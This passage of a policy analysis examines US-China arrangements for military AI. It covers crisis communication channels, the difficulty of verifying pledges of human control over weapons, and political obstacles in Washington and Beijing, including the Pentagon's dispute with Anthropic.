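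Militaries will object that even five facts reveal sensitive information. If Washington admits that a false satellite signal steered its vessel off course, it tells the PLA how to do it again. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Sun Chenghao, also replying to Sisson, wants technical checks within crisis channels to separate real failures from hostile acts. Such checks would probably require each side to hand over data from its own systems, which is a lot to ask of navies that have not yet agreed to exchange Qi's five facts.

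### Exercises, categories and forged messages

The two sides would need a channel for accidents less often if fewer events surprised them. A practice flight by 200 armed drones near Taiwan looks much like the start of an attack. Kahl proposes that each side notify the other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and afterward share what it learned about safety. Sun also proposes that they notify each other of deployments and hold joint crisis simulations.

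The notification memorandum is an obvious place for such a rule, since the ministries can add annexes by consent. It only encourages them to invite observers, at least eight weeks ahead. For drones, a notice giving the dates, the area and a rough number of craft would be enough, and the three to five days' notice in the 1972 agreement would be more realistic than eight weeks. China may be the more reluctant side, because advance notice would reduce Washington's uncertainty. Some PLA thinkers believe that this uncertainty helps to deter the United States, according to the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials that draws partly on Swaine's simulations.

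Shared categories would help officers on both sides describe an incident in the same terms. Sisson distinguishes three technical failures: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, one they cannot, and a signal distorted by natural causes. A government may also disrupt or destroy something, on purpose or by accident. Kahl wants the two countries to agree on definitions of these actions and on a list of ways systems fail.

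Most of these categories describe causes, which nobody knows in the first hour. The collision might come from a software error, a false satellite signal or an order. An officer who had to choose a category immediately would guess, and the other side might later treat a wrong guess as a lie. It would be safer to report the visible effect first (a damaged ship, three injured sailors) and the cause after an investigation.

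Both sides also need to know that a message is genuine. The Washington Times (2020) reported that American officials and specialists feared new crisis links with China could be used for deception. Software that imitates voices has since made such deception easier. Kahl proposes that each government promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications, and that the two agree on ways to verify text and speech.

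The promise would not stop a third country or a criminal group from faking a call from a Chinese admiral, but verification could. Officers might exchange code words in person and replace them regularly, or hang up and call back on a known number. Written messages are easier to protect because the sender can attach a digital signature, which the receiver's computer checks against a key the two sides exchanged beforehand.

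### Unanswered calls

These arrangements depend on China answering when the United States calls. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed into its airspace. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the defense telephone link the two countries had agreed on in 2008, but China refused the call. Freeman and McFarland describe this as one of a long series of such refusals.

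| Year | Event | What happened to the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | Collision of a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | Seizure of the US underwater drone | The defense link apparently went unused |
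| 2020 | Chinese fear of a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart over the defense link |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Austin and Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | Balloon | China refused Austin's call |

Part of the explanation is organizational. Freeman and McFarland argue that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A junior officer who spoke sooner could be accused of being under foreign influence. The Quincy Institute's manual adds that Chinese officers tend to report bad news to their superiors late or not at all. If a Chinese drone caused the collision, China's leaders might hear about it first from Washington.

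But some of the silence is deliberate. Freeman and McFarland write that Beijing thinks crisis hotlines encourage American forces to operate near China by making it safer to do so. Chinese strategists also see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick explanation could waste. In 2021 a Defense Ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while building up its forces in the region. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that Chinese scholars were less united and that some saw value in military exchanges.

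Each explanation applies to a different kind of incident. In 2020 China feared an imminent attack and welcomed the call. Beijing would probably react the same way to an unexplained AI intrusion into its nuclear warning network, because it would urgently want to know what was happening. The collision is more like the 2001 case. Chinese sailors would be injured and the American craft would be in waters where China objects to American patrols, so Chinese leaders might prefer to demand an apology before discussing software. An incident channel is therefore likely to work better in the gravest cases than in the most common ones.

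### Replies, and the record since 2023

Better hotline design can deal with the organizational problem. Freeman and McFarland favor a text-only hotline, proposed by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, that would let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer could confirm receipt while the leadership deliberated, so Washington would at least know that its message had arrived, without Beijing committing itself to anything. Qi's template would make this easier still, because leaders could approve the five headings in advance and let officers fill in the facts.

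Contacts at lower levels might also help. The Quincy Institute recommends regular links between operational military units and advises American officials not to treat an unanswered call as a hostile act. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes hotlines between regional commands as an aspiration, one that China has not yet realized with any country. Unofficial (Track 2) contacts have a better record. In 2020, participants told the Pentagon about China's fears, which helped prompt Milley's reassurance.

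Routine communication has recovered since the balloon crisis. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, and talks under the 1998 agreement resumed the following April. In September 2024 Admiral Paparo spoke by video with the Chinese general responsible for the South China Sea. That month China also notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, according to the Pentagon. The notification is the most relevant of these steps, because China volunteered information about a military activity that could have caused alarm. But China had planned the test, so its leaders had plenty of time to approve the message.

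There is no public evidence that a Chinese officer has answered an American call during a crisis since 2023. The Watch reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed in November 2025 to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual. Ten months after the agreement, the two militaries were still only promising a memorandum on crisis communication.

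The governments can test a new channel before an accident happens. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, often with passages from literature. If the US and China exchanged a weekly practice message about an imaginary drone, they would soon learn whether a Chinese duty officer may confirm receipt without asking Beijing first.

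## Whether a wider pledge could be checked, and who would gain by breaking it

A promise that people will decide when weapons fire is much harder to test than a hotline, which both governments could soon check with a weekly practice message. In the exchange with Sisson, Sun Chenghao writes that a state must be able to demonstrate human control, not just assert it. Biden and Xi could agree in Lima without such proof because neither wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. For uses that both armed forces want to automate, each government needs to know how likely it is to catch the other cheating, and how high that likelihood must be for the pledge to work.

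### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

Arms inspectors usually measure physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). AI gives off no such signal. Researchers are trying to work out what a neural network does by examining its insides, but Fujimoto and Benz consider these methods too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

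A drone that needs an operator's command to fire can be physically identical to one that does not. Autonomy may be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon (Kallenborn (2025), *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*). American technicians could show a Chinese inspector that their drones cannot fire without a command, then load different software once the inspector has left. For this reason the physicist Jürgen Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own (Altmann (2024), *Verification Is Possible*). Reading the code would not solve the problem, and armed forces would find it far too intrusive.

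A drone's hardware gives inspectors some clues. Kallenborn points out that a drone without a specialized AI chip probably cannot choose its own targets, and that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably operates alone. But a modern military drone is likely to have both a chip and a radio, in which case its hardware would not show whether a human chooses its targets. *AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes taking a "hash" of software that inspectors have approved. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Altering the file changes the hash, so inspectors could detect later tampering. However, armed forces have to update drone software to cope with new jamming, and inspectors would need to read every new version.

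### Which technologies states have managed to limit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology explain why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

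| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles since about 1970) | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or limited inspections (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects; states accept intrusive inspections (nuclear fuel) | Worst prospects (drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology) |

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the worst case with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapon technologies and found almost no agreements in that category. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

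Satellites are the most useful case because they moved from one category to another. In 1967, when satellites did few jobs and outsiders could identify them fairly easily, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s satellites had many uses, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. Bad relations do not fully explain the failure, since the same two governments accepted intrusive inspections of missiles in 1987. Still, the theory rests on few cases, and deciding which category each technology belonged to required judgment.

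Kahl applies the theory to AI and finds a "double-distinguishability problem". It is hard to tell whether a drone uses AI, and software that could attack a network may be on civilian as well as military computers. A pledge of human control would be harder still to check, because even if Beijing knew that an American drone used AI to find targets, it would not know whether an officer had to approve the shot.

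The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. That is a good objection to limiting military AI as a whole, but a weaker one to rules about particular uses. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) accepts that a total ban is unworkable but argues that states could prohibit some clearly defined uses if they could check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states should try to manage behavior instead of capabilities. But a government could then respond to a violation only after it had done its damage.

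### Too little openness or too much

Coe and Vaynman described the conflict between verification and secrecy in an earlier paper, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions, and then two governments cannot make a deal even if both would benefit from it.

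Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed weapons inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weakness. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

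To confirm that people approve each attack by an American drone swarm, a Chinese inspector would want to know how many drones each operator controls, how the radio links work and what happens when they fail. The PLA could use the same information to jam the swarm. An American inspector would learn equally useful things about Chinese drones.

Daley adds that AI makes the conflict worse over time. It helps a government detect cheating, but it also helps that government extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when the other side shared it. Each side therefore has to consider what future software might find in the data it hands over. Engineers also cannot decide how much checking is enough, because that is a political judgment. For example, in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven.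 The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

### How much detection a pledge needs

How much checking a pledge needs depends on how tempting it is to break. In a simple model of this, two governments have made a pledge, and each secretly decides whether to keep it.

- A government that breaks the pledge while its rival keeps it gains G.
- A government that keeps the pledge while its rival breaks it loses D.
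- If both keep it or both break it, neither gains an advantage.
- Each government thinks its rival will break the pledge with probability q.
- The rival detects a breach with probability p, and the government that committed it then loses L through retaliation, sanctions or damage to its reputation.

A government that keeps the pledge can expect a loss of qD. One that breaks it can expect (1 − q)G − pL. Keeping the pledge therefore pays when

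pL ≥ (1 − q)G + qD.

The expected penalty, pL, has to outweigh two motives for cheating: the hope of getting ahead, (1 − q)G, and the fear of being the only one to comply, qD. The table applies the formula to three pledges using invented numbers, so only the differences between the rows matter.

| Pledge | G | D | L | Detection needed if q = 0.3 | Detection needed if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
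| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | −5 | 0 | Any | None | None |
| Human approval for attacks by swarms | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Human approval to fire in peacetime encounters | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

For nuclear launch, G is negative because a leader who gave the decision to a machine would be worse off even if nobody found out. For swarms, the two motives add up to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. Dividing by the penalty of 30 gives a required detection rate of about 0.43. For peacetime encounters, the two motives add up to only 1.3, so a small chance of a penalty of 20 can outweigh them.

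Fear accounts for 6 of the 13 points in the swarm case, so even a government with little wish to cheat may do so because it distrusts its rival. An American official who agreed with Dodge and Hochberg (2026) that Beijing intends to cheat would set q at 1, as in the last column. The official would see little point in a pledge on swarms, but could still accept one on peacetime encounters, because the United States would lose little by being the only side to keep it.

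Detection also deters cheating only if a response follows. NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If China expected a penalty of 12 instead of 30 for cheating on swarms, even certain detection would not deter it.

The model assumes that both governments have the same interests, that they choose only once, that every breach is clear and that there are no false alarms. It treats q as fixed, although better monitoring would probably reduce it. It also does not explain why a government would sign, because it omits both the benefits of mutual restraint and the cost of monitoring.

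*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI, and includes both the chance of detecting a violation and the gain from cheating. In its example, each country receives 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught, and 1.0 in an open race. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7, while being caught reduces its payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. A 32 percent chance of detection (0.7 divided by 2.2) is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which might not reassure a military planner. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, and if monitoring takes twice the resources, no agreement is possible from the start. Gan counts only these resources and leaves out the secrets that monitoring reveals,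 which for weapons may well be the greater loss.

### Logs of human approval

Since inspectors cannot establish beforehand that a drone will wait for a command, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 to check afterwards whether it had. Their scheme works in four steps:

1. When an operator orders an attack, a recorder at the control station saves what the operator saw, the command and the time. A second recorder on the drone saves the moment it fired.
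2. Computers reduce each record to a hash. An international body collects the hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct the records.
3. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the body requests some of them, either at random or because an attack looked suspicious.
4. The body calculates the hashes again. If they match the stored ones, nobody has altered the records, and the times show whether the command came before the shot.

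This helps a country prove compliance while revealing fewer military secrets. The records could also show how long an operator looked at each target, which would reveal hurried approvals that both countries' existing standards allow.

But a matching hash shows only that a record has not changed since someone stored it. An army could leave the recorder off or stage the scene in front of it. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would have to send its data to the control station first. It cannot do that if the enemy is jamming the link, which is when armed forces most want autonomy. The United States and China also have no international body that both would trust to do the checking.

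The scheme would suit peacetime encounters better. Armed forces rarely fire at each other in peacetime, so investigators could examine every shot instead of a sample. If the record showed an officer giving the order, a government accused of letting a machine fire would also have a reason to produce it quickly.

### Wreckage, exercises and test procedures

Investigators can also learn from a crashed drone. Kallenborn suggests examining flight logs, images and components, and measuring how fast a drone reacted, since a response within a fraction of a second probably did not wait for a person. If hundreds of drones adapt to events together, an operator is unlikely to be controlling each one. However, drones on programmed routes can also look coordinated without choosing any targets, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn expects such checks to deter the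 worst violations, but not all of them.

Observers at military exercises could count the operators to check whether there were enough to judge each attack. Altmann wants states to accept such observation, which European countries already practice for conventional forces. But the host decides what observers see, and can switch its drones to a more cautious setting during the visit.

Kahl's proposal to exchange testing procedures would reveal less. The two militaries would share the principles and documents they use to test AI in weapons, surveillance and command systems, but not the code. Each side might describe, for example, how it tests that a drone holds its fire after losing its radio link, how many failures it tolerates and who can approve the drone for service. It would not have to disclose the drone's range or radio frequencies. The Washington Times (2024) listed an exchange on testing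 among the American aims for talks with China.

An exchange of descriptions of drone tests cannot show whether the tests took place or whether the drones in service passed them. It would mainly give each side something specific to ask about after an accident. It could also improve safety directly, because engineers who read about the other side's tests may notice one that their own military doesn't run. Neither military wants drones that fire by mistake, so both have some reason to describe their methods honestly.

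Several weak checks may add up to a useful one. If three independent checks each caught one breach in five, together they would catch about 49 percent, more than the 43 percent needed for swarms in the model. In practice the checks would not be independent, because a military that switched off its recorders would also make sure its drones destroyed themselves. Nobody has measured the real detection rates, and most of these checks would produce evidence only after fighting had begun.

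### Methods designed for data centers

Most of the recent research on verifying AI agreements deals with the large data centers where companies train advanced models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The researchers think states could eventually have confidence in such a system. Until engineers make substantial progress, though, governments could in their view get around the technical layers.

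There is also little evidence on how well outsiders could find a hidden data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis, which shows that outsiders can detect one with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. The analysis does not establish how small a facility they could detect, and the paper does not cover how the United States and China would check each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace tools that do not exist yet. Inspections help with data centers, which stay in place, but an inspector would learn little about thousands of drones by examining one.

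*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting verification hardware for the chips inside drones. Such a device might confirm which software a drone is running. The drone's owner could stop the checks and break its promise at any moment, but the other side would notice that the checks had stopped and could respond in kind. The device could therefore serve as a warning in peacetime but would do little once a war had started. It is also unclear whether anyone can turn a promise of human control into a rule that a chip can check.

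The layers that rely on people would transfer more easily. An officer who knows that a unit routinely fires without approval could tell a journalist, a legislator or a foreign intelligence service. Such a disclosure is far more likely in the United States than in China, so Washington would have more reason to fear exposure, and Beijing would learn more about the other side's compliance.

### Promises that nobody checks

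Some pledges may be worth making even if nobody can verify them. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 percent have no oversight. States are evidently willing to sign such agreements, but the figure does not show whether they kept them.

An unverified pledge can still change what an armed force does. A government can write the pledge into its military manuals and its contracts with manufacturers. A crew that has always trained to wait for an order will probably wait for one in a crisis. Legislators can also turn a pledge into domestic law, as the US Congress did with part of the nuclear principle, so that the country's own auditors and courts can help enforce it. The Chinese leadership could impose a rule on the PLA just as firmly, but it could also drop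 the rule without anyone outside knowing.

Reputation is a less reliable safeguard. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that a public promise binds a government because voters and other countries may punish it for breaking its word. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and doubt that reputation would be enough when so much is at stake. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country benefited. The same reasoning suggests that reputation can support a promise about peacetime encounters, where G is small, but not one about weapons that could decide a war.

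Poison gas is the best historical case for unverified pledges. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but did not provide for verification. Britain and Germany both held large stocks during the Second World War, but neither used gas against the other on the battlefield. CNAS (2022) notes that states have refrained from using certain weapons even at the height of total war. Britain and Germany held back partly because each expected the other to retaliate. Italy had ratified the protocol but still used gas in the 1930s against Ethiopia, which could not respond in kind.

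The 1972 convention banning biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union, which joined it and then secretly expanded its program. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged this only in 1992. The Soviet Union could hide the work in laboratories for two decades, whereas soldiers would have noticed a gas attack at once. A promise about when drones may fire in peacetime is closer to the ban on using gas, because the victim would know that a drone had fired, and both countries could retaliate. But either government could break a promise about what software a swarm carries for years without the other finding out, as happened with biological weapons.

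## Political incentives and obstacles in Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi could announce a wider pledge on human control themselves, because a political promise needs no ratification. But their armed forces would have to keep it, and both governments have told those forces to adopt AI faster. In each capital, the pledge would require concessions from officials other than those who would gain most from announcing it.

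### Washington: the president, the Treasury and the Pentagon

Trump has good reason to want a pledge. Analysts told Renshaw and Hunnicutt that he went to Shenzhen hoping to improve his standing after the Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterms, and the trip produced few tangible victories. Sun Chenghao, in the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, had seen an opportunity in Trump's wish to look like a peace president. A president in this position gains much more from a statement that is quick to agree on and easy to describe than from months of work on what "human control" means.

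His next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had already stripped most of the substance from the summit's agenda and was treating it as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Trade will probably dominate their meeting, since AsiaOne reports that cuts in import duties and the future of the tariff truce appear to depend on it. No plan to discuss military AI there had become public by early December.

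The two governments discuss AI through a channel that also handles trade. In July Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, prepared for Xi's visit to Washington in a video call with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). These officials have access to both presidents, but because they also negotiate tariffs, either side can easily make progress on AI depend on a trade concession. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* objects that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety" and might accept binding commitments to produce results for a summit. The Treasury has produced nothing binding so far, and the more immediate problem is that Bessent has no authority over how the Pentagon uses its weapons.

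The burden of a wider commitment would fall mostly on the Pentagon. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth sent senior commanders an AI strategy under the letterhead of the Department of War (2026), the administration's secondary name for the Defense Department. It calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend.) Officers have a practical reason to comply, because exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a budget review. The Pentagon is also supposed to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

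Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It could therefore waive rules the Pentagon wrote to carry out a summit pledge, unless Congress put them into law. The board might waive some of the testing and certification that make human approval more than a formality, though it could hardly overrule the president in public. The strategy lists both testing and certification among the areas where obstacles should be removed.

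A pledge would have some benefit for the US armed forces, since commanders in the Pacific would be safer if Chinese drones also had to wait for an order before firing. But that benefit depends on China keeping its word, and US forces would lose speed either way.

### A Congress wary of both Xi and the Pentagon

The American debate about talking to China does not divide neatly by party, Semafor found after the Beijing summit. *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, expected further engagement to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts, which leaves room for a modest pledge. Senate Democratic leader Charles Schumer, however, called the three-way meeting in Shenzhen "a historic embarrassment". Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and have little reason to celebrate an agreement that Trump made with Xi.

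Several of them nevertheless want limits on military AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes three bills:

- Senator Elissa Slotkin's would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to authorize a nuclear launch, or to carry out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorization.
- Adam Schiff's would give a designated human commander the final say over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons.
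- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict AI in nuclear deployment, fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Slotkin's and Schiff's bills would require more than anything Bessent described after Shenzhen. None is law, and Trump could veto them. If one passed, skeptics would complain that it restricted the United States but not China. But American negotiators could then offer China a joint pledge that added almost no new restrictions on US forces, because they would already have to follow the rule.

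Congress can learn more than the public about the Pentagon's lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must report to Congress each year through 2029 on their approval and deployment. If the US and China pledged to maintain human control of military AI, the committees that receive these reports could ask whether the Pentagon was keeping the pledge. China has no comparable outside check on the PLA.

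### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how it reacts to limits on its use of AI. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic later reportedly asked how the military was using its model Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict that use. The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its rules but would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

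Anthropic left open the possibility of accepting autonomous weapons later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they might prove critical to national defense but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The dispute was also about future uses, since there was no public sign that the Pentagon had put Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and told defense contractors not to work with it. The other model-makers had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Coons called the demand for "complete obedience" a "chilling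 concept".

Courts have disagreed about the designation, which Hegseth made under two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. In October, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted all the court's judges to reconsider. No later ruling had been found by early December.

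Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the Pentagon's decision a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The Pentagon objected to a contractor deciding how the armed forces may fight, and it might accept a limit from the president that it would not accept from a contractor. Directive 3000.09 already restricts autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had not publicly withdrawn it.

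Still, the Pentagon was willing to give up a good deal to keep its options open. Axios noted that the administration was defending the designation in court while looking for a way to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats. The judges' concern would also apply to a pledge with China. Hegseth told the court he feared that a constrained system would stop in the middle of an operation, and a drone that must hold its fire after losing its radio link would do that.

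Hegseth's strategy gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. To refuse a request, companies bound by those contracts could rely on a statute like the one Schiff has proposed, but not on a political pledge like the one made in Lima, because such a pledge does not make any use of AI unlawful.

### Beijing: the party, the PLA and the diplomats

China's Defense Ministry responded to the dispute on 11 March, when a reporter asked about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies and its use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Jiang also criticized unrestricted military use of AI and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death".

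Jiang's statement is broader than the Lima pledge, and it came from the ministry that speaks for the armed forces. American negotiators could quote it when asking for a rule on conventional weapons. But Jiang was criticizing the United States, did not define "relevant", and announced no restriction on the PLA. The ministry also wants the rules made at the United Nations, where China can expect support from countries that resent American military dominance. A two-country agreement would require China to accept its share of the limits.

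Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. The PLA would lose more from a strict pledge than any other Chinese institution, and the 2026 war with Iran seems to have strengthened the PLA's case against one. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited American strikes there as evidence that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", according to AsiaOne. Chen is therefore unlikely to advise Xi to slow the military's adoption of AI.

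China's party leadership has a reason to favor human control that has little to do with accidents. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026) describes a Leninist system that tolerates no independent center of power and treats AI as a tool of political control. A machine that acted without orders would violate that principle, so the leadership can sincerely endorse human control while meaning control by the party. Remler also writes that Chinese companies have no legal grounds or political room to refuse a party request. A dispute like Anthropic's would therefore be very unlikely to become public in China, so outsiders would not learn from it what the PLA had asked for.

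China's leadership also wants recognition as an equal, which it can get largely from the meetings themselves. After the May summit, the White House adopted Beijing's phrase, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If talks already provide this prestige, Beijing has less reason to accept limits on its weapons to gain more. It might still value a joint text that names the two countries as the powers responsible for setting the rules.

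China's diplomats would probably gain the most. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is also formally responsible for work on AI. AsiaOne notes that Washington has no equivalent and divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. China therefore has officials who can keep working on a text from one meeting to the next. But the Foreign Ministry cannot commit the PLA to anything, because the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. A pledge from Xi would therefore mean much more than one from his diplomats, just as a pledge from Trump would mean more than one from Bessent.

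### Chips and copied models

Beijing has used AI talks to complain about American limits on advanced chip sales. After the Geneva meeting in May 2024, the United States criticized China's "misuse of AI", while China protested "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024). Brookings blames part of the difficulty in the talks on a mismatch between political and technical delegates, and recommends keeping export controls off the agenda.

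The dispute over chips does not prevent every agreement. Xi accepted the Lima wording even though Washington had been restricting sales of advanced chips since October 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including on overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. If Bessent's account is right, Xi agreed to human involvement anyway. China has not needed concessions to accept principles that constrain it little. It would have more reason to ask for access to chips in return for a rule that slowed the PLA.

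Washington would be reluctant to ease chip restrictions, the concession China has asked for most persistently, and that concession may be becoming less valuable to China. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a license, because they were trying to build their own, AsiaOne reports. He also played down disagreements with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. The Treasury may run the AI talks, but it does not control those restrictions.

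American officials and analysts also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Remler calls this a way to reproduce a model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The dispute has little to do with who decides to fire a weapon, but it would make it harder to exchange information about testing, because an American official who explained how the Pentagon checks its software could be accused of teaching Chinese engineers.

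### Taiwan and nuclear policy

Taiwan is a harder problem because China's leaders treat it as a matter on which they cannot compromise. Remler explains that asserting sovereignty over Taiwan requires being able to deter or defeat American intervention, and the PLA hopes that AI will help it make decisions faster in such a war. A limit on autonomous weapons would therefore affect the campaign that both armed forces spend the most time planning. The two governments can still agree on other subjects by not mentioning Taiwan. The White House left Taiwan out of its account of the May summit, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* noted, although Xi had reportedly raised it in private.

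Disputes over Taiwan seem to threaten working-level talks more than they threaten joint statements by leaders. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, but four months later Xi agreed to the Lima pledge. Leaders can agree to a one-sentence pledge between disputes, while regular meetings on how to carry it out would have to continue through every new arms sale.

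China has long asked the other nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has refused, partly because allies such as Japan rely on the American nuclear threat to deter conventional attacks. Beijing could demand a mutual promise, which Qi Haotian also favors, before it accepts wider limits on military AI, but it made no such demand in Lima. Insisting on one now would probably mean that China did not want an agreement.

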